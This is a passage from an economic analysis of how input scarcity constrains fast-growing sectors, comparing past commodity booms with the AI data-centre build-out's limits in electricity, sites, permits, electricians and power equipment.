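China's boom after 2000 required far larger quantities of raw materials. Its steel output rose from about 130 million tonnes in 2000 to about 640 million in 2010, or about 17% a year. Much of China's own iron ore was low-grade, so its imports grew even faster, from about 70 million to about 620 million tonnes, or 24% a year. By 2010 Chinese steelmakers were buying more than half of all seaborne iron ore. Over the same decade, China's copper use grew by about 15% a year and its share of world use rose from about 12% to nearly 40%, while the world's mines raised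 their copper output by only about 2% a year.

The price of iron ore rose from less than $30 a tonne in 2000 to nearly $170 in 2011, and copper rose from about $1,800 to about $8,800. China's economy still grew by about 10% a year. A tonne of new steel takes about 1.6 tonnes of ore, so the cost of that ore rose from less than $50 to about $270. That was a large increase for a product that sold for around $700, but steel is a modest part of the cost of a block of flats.

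Mining companies responded slowly to Chinese demand because a new iron mine often needs its own railway and port. Australia's iron ore exports more than quadrupled between 2000 and 2015, and by 2015 the price had fallen back to about $55 a tonne. Copper fell below $5,000 a tonne in 2016. China paid higher prices for about a decade, but its growth was largely unaffected.

China used about 5.5 million tonnes more copper in 2010 than in 2000, but world use rose by only about 4 million tonnes, so use in the rest of the world fell. When a booming sector outbids other buyers, economists call their loss *crowding out*. The figures overstate this effect because many factories had moved to China and taken their demand for copper with them.

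If copper use had kept growing at these rates, China would have needed the world's entire supply by about 2018, but it used about half of the supply that year. Scarcity probably didn't cause the slowdown, since it would have kept metal prices high. Prices fell because new mines were opening just as China's building boom was cooling.

### Supply, substitutes and who paid

Much of the difference between these cases comes from how long suppliers needed to expand production. American planters could clear more land every winter, and cotton became cheaper even as demand soared. Breeders needed about four years to raise a horse and mining companies up to a decade to expand, and in both cases buyers paid more in the meantime. Gutta-percha trees took longest to replace, and the shortage was still growing after half a century. The two wartime shortages differed because an existing supply suddenly disappeared.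 The mills lost half their output during a four-year war, which was too short for other growers to replace the South's cotton.

Substitutes mattered most in those sudden shortages. Spinners could turn to Indian cotton and mine owners to British trees, which were inferior but immediately available. Railways and cable companies had no good substitute for decades, but they kept growing because suppliers could still find more horses and more wild trees. A sector with neither a substitute nor a growing supply would be in much more trouble, but none of the five was in that position for long.

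The price a sector pays for a resource can also leave out the harm its growth does to other people, so the sector can look unconstrained partly because others are going without. Enslaved workers bore much of the harm from producing cheap cotton, and mill hands bore much of the harm from the cotton famine. Collectors who felled gutta-percha trees did not pay for the loss of the forest. In the 2000s, manufacturers outside China paid more for copper without sharing in the Chinese boom.

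None of the five sectors met a permanent ceiling or a permanently lower growth rate, but this is weak evidence of how common those outcomes are. Railways and submarine cables are famous, and were chosen as cases, because they succeeded. An industry that ran out of an essential input while still small would probably have left few records, and nobody would think of it as a fast-growing sector. To estimate how often scarcity stops a sector, a historian would have to list the industries that were growing fast in, say, 1850 and find out what happened to all of them.

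These sectors also grew more slowly than the AI sector has lately. China's ore imports, the fastest-growing input here, rose by 24% a year, about half as fast as electricity use at AI-focused data centres grew in 2025. Suppliers who could double their output in three or four years might still fall behind a buyer whose needs double in less than two.

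## Electricity supply and prices during the AI build-out

Data centres used less than 2% of the world's electricity in 2025, but in some places where they cluster, demand has already outgrown supply. The best-documented case is PJM Interconnection, the largest grid operator in the United States. PJM runs the high-voltage grid for 67 million people in 13 states and the District of Columbia, including Northern Virginia. It pays power plant owners to keep their plants available when demand peaks, and the price has risen elevenfold.

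### How a capacity market works

A grid needs enough power plants for its worst hours, such as a cold January morning. Some of these plants hardly run for the rest of the year, so their owners cannot cover their costs by selling electricity alone. PJM therefore holds auctions for *capacity*, in which owners promise to keep a certain number of megawatts available for a year, starting in June. Customers pay for this on top of the electricity they use.

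Before each auction, PJM forecasts that year's peak demand and adds a reserve in case plants break down. It accepts the cheapest offers first and pays every accepted plant the same price. PJM also decides in advance how much it will pay at each level of supply, with higher prices when reserves would be low.

Suppose existing plants can supply 100,000 megawatts, and their owners will keep them open for $50 a day per megawatt. If PJM needs 99,000 megawatts, it pays about that price, or $1.8 billion over the year. If it needs 101,000 and nobody can finish a new plant in time, the price rises to the most PJM will pay, say $325. The existing plants then receive $11.9 billion, so a 2% increase in demand raises the bill more than sixfold.

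According to Calpine Solutions' *PJM’s 2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Clears at the FERC-Approved Price Cap* (2025), PJM's forecast peak demand for 2027/28 was 5,250 megawatts higher than for the year before, and data centres accounted for 5,100 of those megawatts. New plants and upgrades added only 774 megawatts. Old plants were also closing, as the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission notes, and the region had not seen rapid growth in demand for nearly twenty years.

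### The July 2026 auction

The table gives the results of five auctions, taken from PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026). The last three had a price cap, which PJM agreed with the governors of its states and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). The third column shows PJM's estimate of what most of the region would have paid without the cap.

| Year (June to May) | Price ($ a day per megawatt) | Price without cap | Total charges ($ billion) | Reserve margin |
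|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | 28.92 | – | 2.2 | 20.4% |
| 2025/26 | 269.92 | – | 14.7 | 18.5% |
| 2026/27 | 329.17 | 388.57 | 16.1 | 18.9% |
| 2027/28 | 333.44 | 529.80 | 16.4 | 14.9% |
| 2028/29 | 325.00 | 554.72 | 16.4 | 14.7% |

In the July 2026 auction for 2028/29, the price reached the cap and PJM still bought 6,831 megawatts less than it needed to meet its reliability standard, which allows for a power shortage about once in ten years. As PJM (2026) explains, a shortfall in the auction means running the grid with thinner reserves and more risk. This does not necessarily lead to blackouts.

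In PJM's simulation, removing the cap raises the price by 71% but supply by only 77 megawatts, or 0.06%, a supply elasticity of about 0.001. Customers would have paid $13.3 billion more for almost the same plants. The simulation uses the offers that owners made under the cap, and some might have offered more capacity without it. PJM also held the auction only 23 months ahead, instead of the usual three years or more, which left little time to build new plants. The elasticity over ten years must be far higher.

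So far, though, investors have hardly responded. The price had been about ten times its 2024/25 level for three auctions, yet new plants and upgrades contributed only 525 megawatts in July, less than in the auction before. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026), published by the state of New Jersey, gives two reasons: investors don't know how many data centres will be built, and they expect PJM to change its rules. The cap may also have deterred some investors.

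As of 5 December 2026, PJM planned to hold the next auction, for 2029/30, on 9 December, and consumer advocates from five states had asked FERC to postpone it, according to Focal News' *Maryland, Four Other States Urge FERC to Delay PJM Capacity Auction* (2026). The price cannot exceed $337.83, the cap in PJM's *2029/2030 RPM Base Residual Auction Planning Period Parameters* (2026), so the size of any shortfall will be more informative than the price.

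### How much of the bill comes from data centres

Monitoring Analytics, an independent company, watches PJM's markets for abuse and publishes estimates of what drives prices. Its president, Joseph Bowring, told Utility Dive that data centres were responsible for $6.3 billion of the charges in the July auction, or 38%. He put their share over four auctions at $29.4 billion out of $63.6 billion, or 46%.

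The monitor estimates this by calculating what each auction would have cost if PJM had left existing and expected data centres out of its forecast. Without them, the 2027/28 auction would have cost about $9.9 billion instead of $16.4 billion. Most of the difference comes from the higher price everyone pays for plants that would have been there anyway, rather than from payments for plants that serve data centres. Much of that increase is scarcity rent. The monitor's estimate is lower for the July auction than for the first of the four, but the cap limits how far data centres can raise the price, so the lower estimate doesn't mean they matter less now.

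Capacity is a small part of the cost of wholesale electricity. In 2025, wholesale electricity in PJM cost $67 billion in total. Energy made up 60% of this, transmission 22% and capacity about 16%, according to Utility Dive (2026). The total was $23.5 billion higher than in 2024, and those shares imply that more than half of the increase came from energy and about a third from capacity. Natural gas, which fuels many of PJM's plants, was over 50% more expensive in 2025 than in 2024, so energy prices would have risen even without new data centres.

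Wholesale costs then reached $56.7 billion for the part of 2026 that the monitor had covered by August, up 46% from a year earlier. Howland (2026) reports in *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs* that the monitor attributed 9% of this to data-centre load. That is compatible with data centres' much larger share of capacity charges. If they account for 46% of capacity charges, which make up 16% of the total, they account for about 7% of the total through those charges alone. The auction charges also run until May 2029, so customers have yet to pay most of them.

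### Whether demand or auction design is to blame

Bowring blames data-centre demand and PJM's failure to treat it separately from other demand. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centres, blames PJM. *$12B of US ratepayers' money wasted on a modeling mistake* (Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) rebuilds the model PJM uses to decide how much capacity it needs, and concludes that PJM underestimates the capacity of its existing plants by about 4 gigawatts. Gas turbines produce more power in cold air, and owners have protected their plants against freezing since a storm in December 2022 knocked many out.

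They estimate that counting those 4 gigawatts would have saved customers $6.7 billion in the auction for 2025/26 and $4.9 billion in the next. They also criticise PJM's auction for offering only one-year contracts, which start too soon for anyone to build a plant, and for paying old plants the same high price needed to attract new ones.

The two explanations overlap. For 2025/26, the monitor attributes about $9.3 billion to data centres and SemiAnalysis attributes $6.7 billion to bad modelling, which together exceed the auction's total cost of $14.7 billion. Each estimate changes one factor and holds the others constant. When supply is this tight, removing a few gigawatts of demand or finding a few gigawatts of supply sharply lowers the price, so both estimates can be right.

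PJM's own figures support SemiAnalysis's view of how much the modelling matters. The capacity PJM bought from gas plants rose by 5,639 megawatts between the last two auctions, mainly because PJM gave existing plants a higher rating, some coal plants switched to gas, and some plants that had sat out the previous auction took part. The first big price jump also coincided with a new rating method that reduced the capacity PJM credited to many plants. But SemiAnalysis sells its rebuilt model to clients, so some caution is warranted. Even its extra 3.8 gigawatts would have filled only 56% of the shortfall in July.

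The demand forecast is also uncertain. PJM expects data-centre demand to grow by as much as 70 gigawatts by 2038 (Howland, 2026, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*). But by November 2026 utilities had cut their forecasts for large customers so much that analysts at the bank Jefferies thought the July shortfall of about 6,800 megawatts might shrink to 630 (Howland, 2026, *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*). Developers often ask several utilities for power for the same project, so some of the demand cut from the forecasts may never have existed. Some may have gone elsewhere, since Boswall and colleagues find that many developers have ruled out PJM.

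Supply probably became so tight mainly because of data-centre demand, actual or forecast, since hardly any other demand was growing. The auction's design is probably the main reason customers have paid so much for so little new supply.

### Retail prices in other states and countries

Wiser, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues (2025), at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, compared US states between 2019 and 2024 and found that average retail electricity prices tended to rise less where demand grew faster. In North Dakota, demand grew by almost 40%, partly because of data centres, and the price fell by about 3 cents a kilowatt-hour after inflation. In Virginia, demand grew by 14% and the price fell by about 1 cent.

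The likely reason is that much of a power bill pays for wires, poles and plants that cost the same however much electricity flows. If a utility with spare capacity sells more electricity, each customer pays a smaller share of those fixed costs. This benefit no longer holds once the utility has to build more capacity. The study's data end before June 2025, when PJM's first big price jump began to reach bills. Boswall and colleagues report that household bills in PJM have since risen by about 20%. The study is therefore good evidence that data centres need not raise prices, but only weak evidence about what happens once the spare capacity is used up.

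China has avoided a shortage by building generating capacity much faster. Its electricity use grew by 5% in 2025, or roughly 490 terawatt-hours, about as much as all the world's data centres used that year. It added more than 500 gigawatts of capacity, around ten times as much as the United States. Most of that was solar and wind, which produce less electricity per gigawatt than gas or coal, but the gap is still very large. Data centres use only about 1% of China's electricity, compared with 4% to 5% in the United States, and Chinese AI firms are more often short of advanced chips than of power. Slow growth in electricity supply would therefore constrain the same AI sector more in Virginia than in much of China, where power is ample.

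Ireland has rationed new data centres' access to the grid by refusing connections rather than through price. Data centres used 22% of the country's metered electricity in 2024, and by then the grid operator had largely stopped accepting new ones around Dublin. In December 2025 the regulator decided to admit new data centres if they brought generators or batteries to match their own demand.

### What an AI firm can afford to pay

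A cloud company that rents out a server with eight AI chips at $2 an hour per chip, roughly the going rate for Nvidia's H100 in 2025, earns about $140,000 if the server is rented all year. With cooling, the server draws 12 kilowatts, or about 105,000 kilowatt-hours a year. At 5.5 cents a kilowatt-hour, a low price for a large American customer, the power costs about $5,800, or 4% of revenue. If the power price doubled and the company passed on the whole increase, the rent would rise from $2 to about $2.08 an hour per chip.

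Electricity's share of the rent would be 6% at 8.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, which is closer to what American industry pays on average. If competition halved the rent to $1, the share would be 8% even at the lower electricity price, so an input's cost share can grow without its own price rising.

At a capacity price of $325 a day per megawatt, the server's 12 kilowatts cost about $1,420 a year, compared with $130 at the 2024/25 price. This elevenfold rise has cost the cloud company less than 1% of its revenue, which seems too little to make it cancel a data centre.

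The server earns $1.33 for every kilowatt-hour it uses. An aluminium smelter earns around 20 cents, since it needs about 14 kilowatt-hours to make a kilogram of metal that sells for roughly $3. If the smelter and the cloud company bid for power from the same station, the smelter would drop out at a much lower price. The cloud company would crowd out the smelter, much as China's boom crowded out other copper users.

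The example shows that expensive electricity is unlikely to stop the AI sector while electricity remains this small a part of its costs, but the sector may still be unable to get the electricity it needs. One cloud company can outbid a smelter, but once AI firms are bidding mainly against each other, a higher price only determines which of them gets the power. In July, PJM accepted all but 77 megawatts of the year-round capacity that owners offered, leaving almost none to buy.

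Buyers' high ability to pay can also prolong a shortage. Higher prices usually ease a shortage partly because buyers use less, but the buyers causing this one have little reason to cut back.

### Ways round the grid

Many AI firms have chosen to generate their own power rather than wait for a grid connection. By early 2026 the research firm Cleanview had counted 46 planned data-centre projects in the United States that intended to do so, with a combined capacity of 56 gigawatts. Most of this capacity was gas-fired, and most had not yet been built. The AI company xAI started up a data centre in Memphis in 2024 with gas turbines mounted on trailers, and in 2025 the county gave it a permit for 15 permanent turbines. Residents have objected to the pollution, which the company does not pay for.

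On-site gas power is more expensive than grid power, but not prohibitively so. Boswall and colleagues estimate that 3.8 gigawatts of reliable gas capacity would cost around $10 billion to build, or $2,600 a kilowatt. If a data centre buys 25% more capacity than it needs, in case a turbine fails, and pays 12% a year on the investment, the capital cost comes to 4.5 cents a kilowatt-hour. Gas at $4 per million British thermal units adds about 3.6 cents, and maintenance perhaps 1 cent. At the total of about 9 cents, power would cost 7% of the revenue from the server in the earlier example, instead of 4%.

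A company that pays the extra cost of on-site gas avoids the wait for a grid connection. If the server stood idle for a year, the company would lose $140,000 in revenue, more than 35 times the extra annual cost of powering it with on-site gas. The power plant is also cheap compared with the data centre it supplies. A one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $40 billion or more, including the chips.

However, generating power on site only partly solves the problem, because it adds to demand for gas turbines and gas. Firms that leave the grid join a long queue for turbines. If all 56 gigawatts ran constantly, they would burn about 12 billion cubic feet of gas a day, around a tenth of US production. That much demand would raise the price of gas, and so the price of electricity for everyone still on the grid.

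Solar panels with batteries need no turbines and little fuel. Baranko, Campbell and colleagues estimated in *Fast, scalable, clean, and cheap enough* (2024) that electricity from an off-grid system in the United States that gets 90% of its energy from the sun and the rest from gas would cost 10.9 cents a kilowatt-hour, compared with 8.6 cents for gas alone. At that price, power would cost 8% of the server's revenue. Batteries have become much cheaper since then. The energy think tank Ember calculates that supplying a constant one gigawatt in a place as sunny as Las Vegas would require five or six gigawatts of panels and 17 gigawatt-hours of batteries.

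The panels would cover about 30,000 acres, or 47 square miles, which rules out most places near cities. Each acre would still supply more than thirty times as much energy as an acre of Wrigley's woodland, and would supply it as electricity instead of heat. Few large data centres run mainly on their own solar power yet, but in December 2025 Google's parent company, Alphabet, agreed to buy Intersect, which builds solar and battery projects, for $4.75 billion.

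The cheapest way to get more from the grid may be for new users to switch off during the few hours of the year when it has no spare capacity. *Rethinking Load Growth* (Norris et al., 2025) estimates that US grids could take on 76 gigawatts of new demand without new plants if the new users cut their annual consumption by 0.25%, equivalent to switching off completely for about 22 hours. The estimate doesn't account for bottlenecks in the wires, so the real figure is probably lower.

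Losing 22 hours of rent on the server would cost its owner about $350, so the owner would come out well ahead if it could avoid the $1,420 capacity charge in exchange. A customer in the middle of a long training run might object, but the operator could move some work to another region or run on batteries for a few hours. PJM is developing rules, which it calls "Connect and Manage", that would let data centres connect sooner if they accept power cuts when supply is short. *PJM Widens Response to Data Center Load as Capacity Shortfalls Deepen* (Patel, 2026) describes these rules as part of a wider set of reforms. Texas passed a law in 2025 that lets its grid operator cut off large new users in an emergency.

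So far there is little sign that high prices alone make demand more flexible. In the July auction, customers offered to cut their use by 7,017 megawatts when PJM asks, about 280 megawatts less than in the previous auction.

### Who pays

If its utility passed on the full charge, a household that uses 2 kilowatts at the peak would pay about $240 a year for capacity at $325 per megawatt-day, up from $20 at the 2024/25 price. It would pay an extra $18 a month for service that has become less reliable. PJM charges everyone the same price, so the household would pay more even though it did not cause the shortage.

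In March 2026 Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies pledged at the White House to protect consumers from price rises caused by their data centres. Bowring told Utility Dive that the companies cannot keep this promise under PJM's current rules, because the single auction spreads the cost over everyone. He proposes that data centres contract for their own power plants, and that PJM hold a separate auction, with 15-year contracts, for those that cannot do so. Households would then pay what capacity would have cost without the data centres.

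PJM has proposed a less complete solution, a one-time purchase to fill the July shortfall. It would offer contracts of up to 15 years, at an average of no more than $555 a day per megawatt, and divide the cost among areas based on how much their large customers' demand is growing. FERC largely accepted the plan in September but suspended it for five months to settle some details, and PJM now hopes to start on 1 March 2027, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Files Amended Reliability Backstop Proposal* (2026).

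PJM can bill an area, but only the states can decide which customers there will pay. Boswall and colleagues noted in August that no state had yet passed a rule on this. They also warn that nobody has committed to buying the capacity, so households could be paying for unneeded plants until 2043 if the data centres never arrive. Maryland's consumer advocate estimates that customers could pay up to $562 million (Azhar, 2026, *Maryland Consumer Advocate Challenges PJM Plan to Buy Power*). In a separate dispute, advocates from five states complain that a FERC order on large customers does not settle who pays for new transmission lines (Howland, 2026, *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*).

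State regulators have made more progress with the charges they control. Since 2025 Ohio has required new data centres served by the utility AEP to pay for at least 85% of the power they sign up for, even if they use less, for up to 12 years. Virginia has approved similar minimum payments, starting in 2027. After the Ohio rule took effect, developers' requests for power from AEP fell from 30 gigawatts to 13.

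## Sites, skilled builders and equipment

Even a data centre that generates its own power needs a site, electricians to wire it and transformers to distribute the electricity. Higher prices increase the supply of all three, but only after months or years.

### Land and suitable sites

The campus that the developer Crusoe built for OpenAI and Oracle in Abilene, Texas, has a capacity of 1.2 gigawatts and covers roughly 1,000 acres. One gigawatt therefore takes a little over 800 acres, and solar panels to supply it would take about 30,000 more. *Data center demand exceeds expectations as H1 2026 absorption hits record* (Steele, 2026) reports that the property company JLL counted 66 gigawatts under construction in North America. At Abilene's density, these would fit on 55,000 acres, or 0.006% of US farmland. With solar panels they would need about 2 million acres, or 0.2%, and capacity would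 have to double almost nine more times to need all US farmland.

Bare land is cheap relative to the total cost of a data centre. An average acre of American farmland was worth about $4,350 in 2025, while land for data centres in northern Virginia has recently sold for roughly $2 million to $4 million an acre. Even at $3 million an acre, the land for a one-gigawatt data centre would cost about $2.5 billion, or 6% of the project's total cost of $40 billion or more.

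Buyers pay hundreds of times the farm price for land because of what comes with it. According to the consulting firm RSM, developers were drawn to their traditional locations by nearby major internet exchanges, enough electricity and water, available workers and a low risk of natural disasters. Those locations are filling up. According to CBRE's *North American Data Center Demand Continues to Outpace Supply Despite Record Construction* (2026), only 11 of the nearly 4,500 megawatts of data-centre space in northern Virginia were vacant in mid-2026.

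Rents do not always rise fastest where space is scarcest. In the first half of 2026, asking rents for large blocks of space rose by 19% around New York and 14.5% in Atlanta, but by only 1.5% in northern Virginia and not at all in Silicon Valley. CBRE, another property company, says the tightest markets had too few deals to move rents.

Developers have responded by building elsewhere. JLL finds that 77% of the capacity under construction is now in newer markets such as West Texas, Ohio and Louisiana. *The Great Power Secession* (Hester, 2026) describes one developer with a permit for 7.65 gigawatts of gas-fired generation on a single ranch in West Texas. Training a model doesn't require a site near its users, so a remote ranch with gas and a fibre connection can replace an expensive plot in Virginia for much of the work. The supply of sites is therefore fairly elastic, as long as developers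 can get permission somewhere.

### Permission to build

American communities are becoming less willing to host data centres. By the end of June 2026, they had passed more than 300 bans or temporary pauses (moratoria) since 2023, most of them in 2026 (Chang, 2026, *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans*). By 7 October the number was nearly 500, according to KGTV's *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026). The two counts may use different definitions, so the increase is approximate. In JLL's report, 79% of Americans support US leadership in AI, but only 14% support data-centre development in their own community.

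Most of these local bans have had little effect on construction. SemiAnalysis checked the projects in areas with moratoria one by one and found that only three, totaling 2.3 of 21 gigawatts, were likely to be late, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. SemiAnalysis expects 38 gigawatts to come online in 2027. Many bans cover places where nobody was about to build. In Maine, for example, developers had plans for less than 5 megawatts when the legislature passed a statewide ban, which the governor vetoed.

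Other figures suggest much more disruption. Hall reports that local resistance delayed or blocked at least 75 US projects worth $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026, as much as in all of 2025. The two findings are compatible if most of those projects were at an early stage. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, find that experienced developers hold land in several places and often withdraw a proposal before a vote, then file it in a friendlier county. As long as friendlier counties remain, a ban in one county causes the developer only some delay and expense.

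Statewide pauses are harder to avoid. On 14 July New York became the first state to impose one, stopping environmental permits for new data centres of 50 megawatts or more, according to ECOS, an association of state environmental agencies. The pause lasts one year, according to Inside Climate News' *New York Becomes First State in the Nation to Pause New Hyperscale*.

Texas matters far more, because it has more data-centre capacity built or under construction than any other state. In early August its governor, Greg Abbott, paused new grid connections for data centres and ordered an audit of those waiting. The research firm BloombergNEF estimated that this put 49.8 gigawatts, about 20% of the US pipeline, at risk of delay, according to Utility Dive. In September Abbott extended the pause to environmental permits (Cobler, 2026, *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers*).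 A month later the campaign group Public Citizen complained that the state was still issuing them, but the agency responsible said it was complying with the pause (Foxhall, 2026, *Watchdog group criticizes TCEQ for advancing data center permits*). SemiAnalysis's figure of 2.3 gigawatts excludes the Texas permit pause, so it could be much too low.

Permits can delay even a rich company that has already found its land. Oracle planned to power a campus in New Mexico with gas turbines, but state regulators doubted that the turbines could stay under a pollution threshold. In April 2026 Oracle switched to fuel cells, which pollute less but need the same new gas pipeline. The state had refused in March to let the pipeline cross state land, and in May federal regulators ordered a full review. Oracle was still promising the site for the first half of 2027 when Knuhtsen and colleagues estimated that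 it would first get power in 2029.

### Electricians

About 819,000 electricians worked in the United States in 2024, with median pay of $62,350 a year, according to the federal Bureau of Labor Statistics. The bureau projects 81,000 openings a year over the following decade, but expects employment to grow by only 9% over the whole period. About nine in ten of those openings would come from workers retiring or changing jobs, and the workforce would grow by fewer than 8,000 a year.

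The Abilene campus had more than 6,000 workers on site in autumn 2025, or about 5,000 per gigawatt. If a third of them were electricians and all 66 gigawatts under construction were staffed at that level at once, the sites would need 110,000 electricians, 13% of the national total. The real number is lower because sites reach their busiest stage at different times. Still, at the bureau's projected growth rate, the country would take 14 years to add 110,000 electricians.

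Data-centre builders can easily afford to outbid other employers. If a one-gigawatt site employs 5,000 people for two years at $150,000 a year each, including overtime and housing, labour costs $1.5 billion, less than 4% of the project's total. Paying workers 30% more would add $450 million. If every server earned as much as the one in the earlier electricity example, a gigawatt of servers would bring in nearly $12 billion a year, so opening the site two weeks sooner would cover the extra pay.

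In the short run, higher pay mostly moves electricians from one employer to another. Callen (2025), in *AI's Hidden Bottleneck*, points out that the electricians who wire AI campuses also work on hospitals and chip factories. Callen runs a company that sells software to builders, and so has an interest in describing construction as the bottleneck, but the overlap is real. A few responses add labour quickly. If every electrician worked 10% longer, it would be like adding 82,000 electricians. Hall notes that about 30% of unionised electricians are at or near retirement age, and good pay might persuade some to stay on. Apprentices also do useful work while they train.

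Over five years or more, higher pay should enlarge the workforce, provided young people believe the higher pay will last. Someone who starts an apprenticeship in 2026 qualifies in 2030 or 2031, by which time the current sites will be finished. But electricians can work on many other kinds of building, so the apprentice takes a smaller risk than an investor in a factory that makes equipment only for data centres.

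Builders can also do more of the work in factories. Prefabricated modules arrive with much of the wiring and cooling equipment already in place, so fewer skilled workers have to travel to the site. Prefabrication can save less time than planned. A developer in New Jersey used it to try to deliver the first 50 megawatts for the cloud company Nebius in four months. The building went up very fast, but installing the equipment was slower. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that the job took 10 or 11 months, which is still fast for the industry.

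### Turbines, transformers and grid connections

The table gives waiting times and price changes from Hall and from Knuhtsen and colleagues. Hall's turbine price comes from a release by the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie.

| Input | Wait | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | 3–4 years in major US markets, 7–10 in some cities | – |
| Gas turbine | GE Vernova has sold its output through 2028 | up 195% |
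| High-voltage transformer | 2–5 years | up 77% since before the pandemic |
| Tap-changer bushing (a transformer part) | 3–5 years | – |

A shortage of one small part can delay a much larger machine. A transformer cannot leave the factory without its bushings, which insulate the conductors, and a data centre cannot open without the transformer. In the production formula, the elasticity of substitution between these parts is close to zero.

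Higher prices have done little to reduce demand, because a gigawatt of data-centre capacity loses about $1 billion in revenue each month it stands idle. Manufacturers therefore ration equipment through a waiting list. Buyers of on-site power systems typically pay 10% to 15% of the price in advance to hold a place, which favours firms with plenty of cash. If a buyer drops out, the manufacturer gives its place to the next buyer on the list.

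Some buyers have found substitutes. Knuhtsen and colleagues find that American firms increasingly buy from Chinese manufacturers, sometimes through intermediaries. OpenAI's 1.4-gigawatt campus in Shackelford County, Texas, which has no grid connection, uses more than 500 gas engines of 4.25 megawatts each, according to SemiAnalysis. Different factories make smaller engines and large turbines, so the engines add to the supply of generators. But they still burn gas, which may also run short in places without a pipeline.

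### Why manufacturers expand slowly

A new factory takes two or three years to open. Hitachi Energy, which makes transformers, announced a plant in Virginia in September 2025 and expects it to start operating in 2028. The company will then need many years of orders to recover its investment.

Suppose a factory costs $1 billion, opens after two and a half years and runs for 20. It earns $250 million a year if the boom lasts and $50 million if demand falls back. With a required return of 10% a year, those earnings are worth about $1.7 billion today in the first case and $0.3 billion in the second. The manufacturer expects to break even only if it thinks the boom has about a 50% chance of lasting. If it already owns other factories, it needs better odds, because the extra output will lower the price of everything it sells. Waiting a year to see whether demand holds up may look safer, particularly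 with a full order book.

Turbine makers have reason to be careful about adding capacity. A boom in American gas plants collapsed after 2002, leaving the industry with far too much capacity, and in 2017 GE announced 12,000 job cuts in its power business as orders fell again. Investors in the AI build-out also remember the optical fibre that telephone companies laid in the late 1990s, years before anyone needed it. Gorshkov and Hentov argue in *The AI value chain* that this build-out is different because physical supply is running behind demand. That is true today, but it is weak evidence about demand in 2035, when manufacturers will still be recovering the cost of a factory that opens in 2028.

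Manufacturers also struggle to tell real demand from speculation. By April 2026, large users had asked the Texas grid operator for more than 410 gigawatts, nearly five times the grid's record demand. Knuhtsen and colleagues judge that 311 gigawatts of this was for data centres that will probably never be built. The queue still reached 474 gigawatts by August, when the law firm quoted in Troutman Pepper Locke's *Texas’ 474GW Data Centre Ramp up in Doubt* (2026) warned of a delay of "indeterminate duration".

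According to the newsletter Powerstack, OpenAI and Oracle discussed expanding Abilene from 1.2 to 2 gigawatts but dropped the idea because of disputes over financing and OpenAI's shifting forecasts of its own demand. Meta immediately showed interest in the space. A transformer maker could see this as a sign that demand is unreliable, or that there will always be another buyer.

Deposits help deter speculative applications for grid connections because speculators without customers are less willing to pay them. BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) compares policies for managing grid queues in 17 markets and finds stronger evidence for rules that make applicants risk money than for rules that only require paperwork. Most of the policies are too new to show whether they speed up connections. Ten-year purchase commitments would let equipment manufacturers expand with much less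 risk, but buyers would bear the loss if demand faded.

### How late the build-out is

Hall's finding that only five of the 16 gigawatts announced for 2026 were under construction comes from the research firm Sightline Climate (2026). Sightline tracked 777 data centres of more than 50 megawatts, about 140 of them due in 2026. About 11 gigawatts showed no sign of construction, although building usually takes 12 to 18 months. Sightline expected 30% to 50% of the 2026 capacity to be late. Hall applies the figures to the United States, but Latitude Media (2026) reports that they cover the whole world. Of the 110 projects due in 2025, 26% were late, and smaller and newer developers tended to have the longest delays.

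These figures are compatible with fast growth. Nearly six gigawatts came online in 2025, a record, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). If half of the 16 gigawatts missed the deadline, the remaining eight would still be a third more than in 2025. If 30% missed it, the increase would be almost 90%.

Knuhtsen and colleagues think Sightline's count is badly wrong. Satellite images show that two American companies alone had more than five gigawatts under construction. They argue that Sightline mostly tracks publicly announced projects, including the least realistic. Over six months, their own forecast for the end of 2026 changed by about 1% for data centres that the largest cloud companies build for themselves, and by less than 5% for those that developers rent out. These companies are clients of SemiAnalysis, but satellite images are better evidence of construction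 than press releases.

Other estimates vary just as widely. The bank Jefferies found in June that work had begun on half of the US capacity due in 2026, according to ServerNews' *В США начали строить лишь половину ЦОД, которые должны заработать* (2026). *AI Data Center Build Advances at Full Speed* (Arnold, 2026) reports just over 23 gigawatts under construction worldwide, about a third of what JLL counts in North America. Much of the difference comes from what each firm includes. JLL reports that the Dallas area gained more than 2 gigawatts in the first half of 2026, while CBRE counts only 1.4 gigawatts across all the data centres in that market. Following one firm's count over time is therefore safer than comparing two firms' counts.

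JLL counted 35 gigawatts under construction at the end of 2025, according to GlobeSt (2026), and 66 gigawatts six months later. Tenants had already committed to 95% of the later total. New plans grew more slowly for a time. Developers added 25 gigawatts to their pipeline in the last quarter of 2025, half as much as in the quarter before, according to Wood Mackenzie data reported by Munis (2026).

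A large amount of construction can also be a sign of delays. If the amount under way is steady, yearly completions equal that amount divided by the average building time. With 66 gigawatts under way, developers would finish 33 gigawatts a year if projects took two years, but only 22 if they took three. Completions are therefore a better measure than construction, but a full count for 2026 is not yet available.

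*Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) forecasts that the world will add more than 50 gigawatts of datacenter capacity in 2027, about as much as it had built in total by 2024. It identifies 40 campuses that total over 24 gigawatts, most of them more than half finished. The investor Brad Gerstner guesses that only about 25 gigawatts will open that year. Even that would be several times Sightline's total for 2025, though Sightline probably missed a lot of capacity. So far, slow inputs have mainly delayed individual projects and made them more expensive, while total capacity has still grown faster each year.

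### Crowding out

When a booming industry hires an electrician away from a hospital builder, the builder has less skilled labor. The economists Max Corden and Peter Neary modeled the general case in 1982, with an oil or gas boom in mind. Their model divides an economy into a booming sector, other industries that sell on world markets, and services that people can buy only locally.

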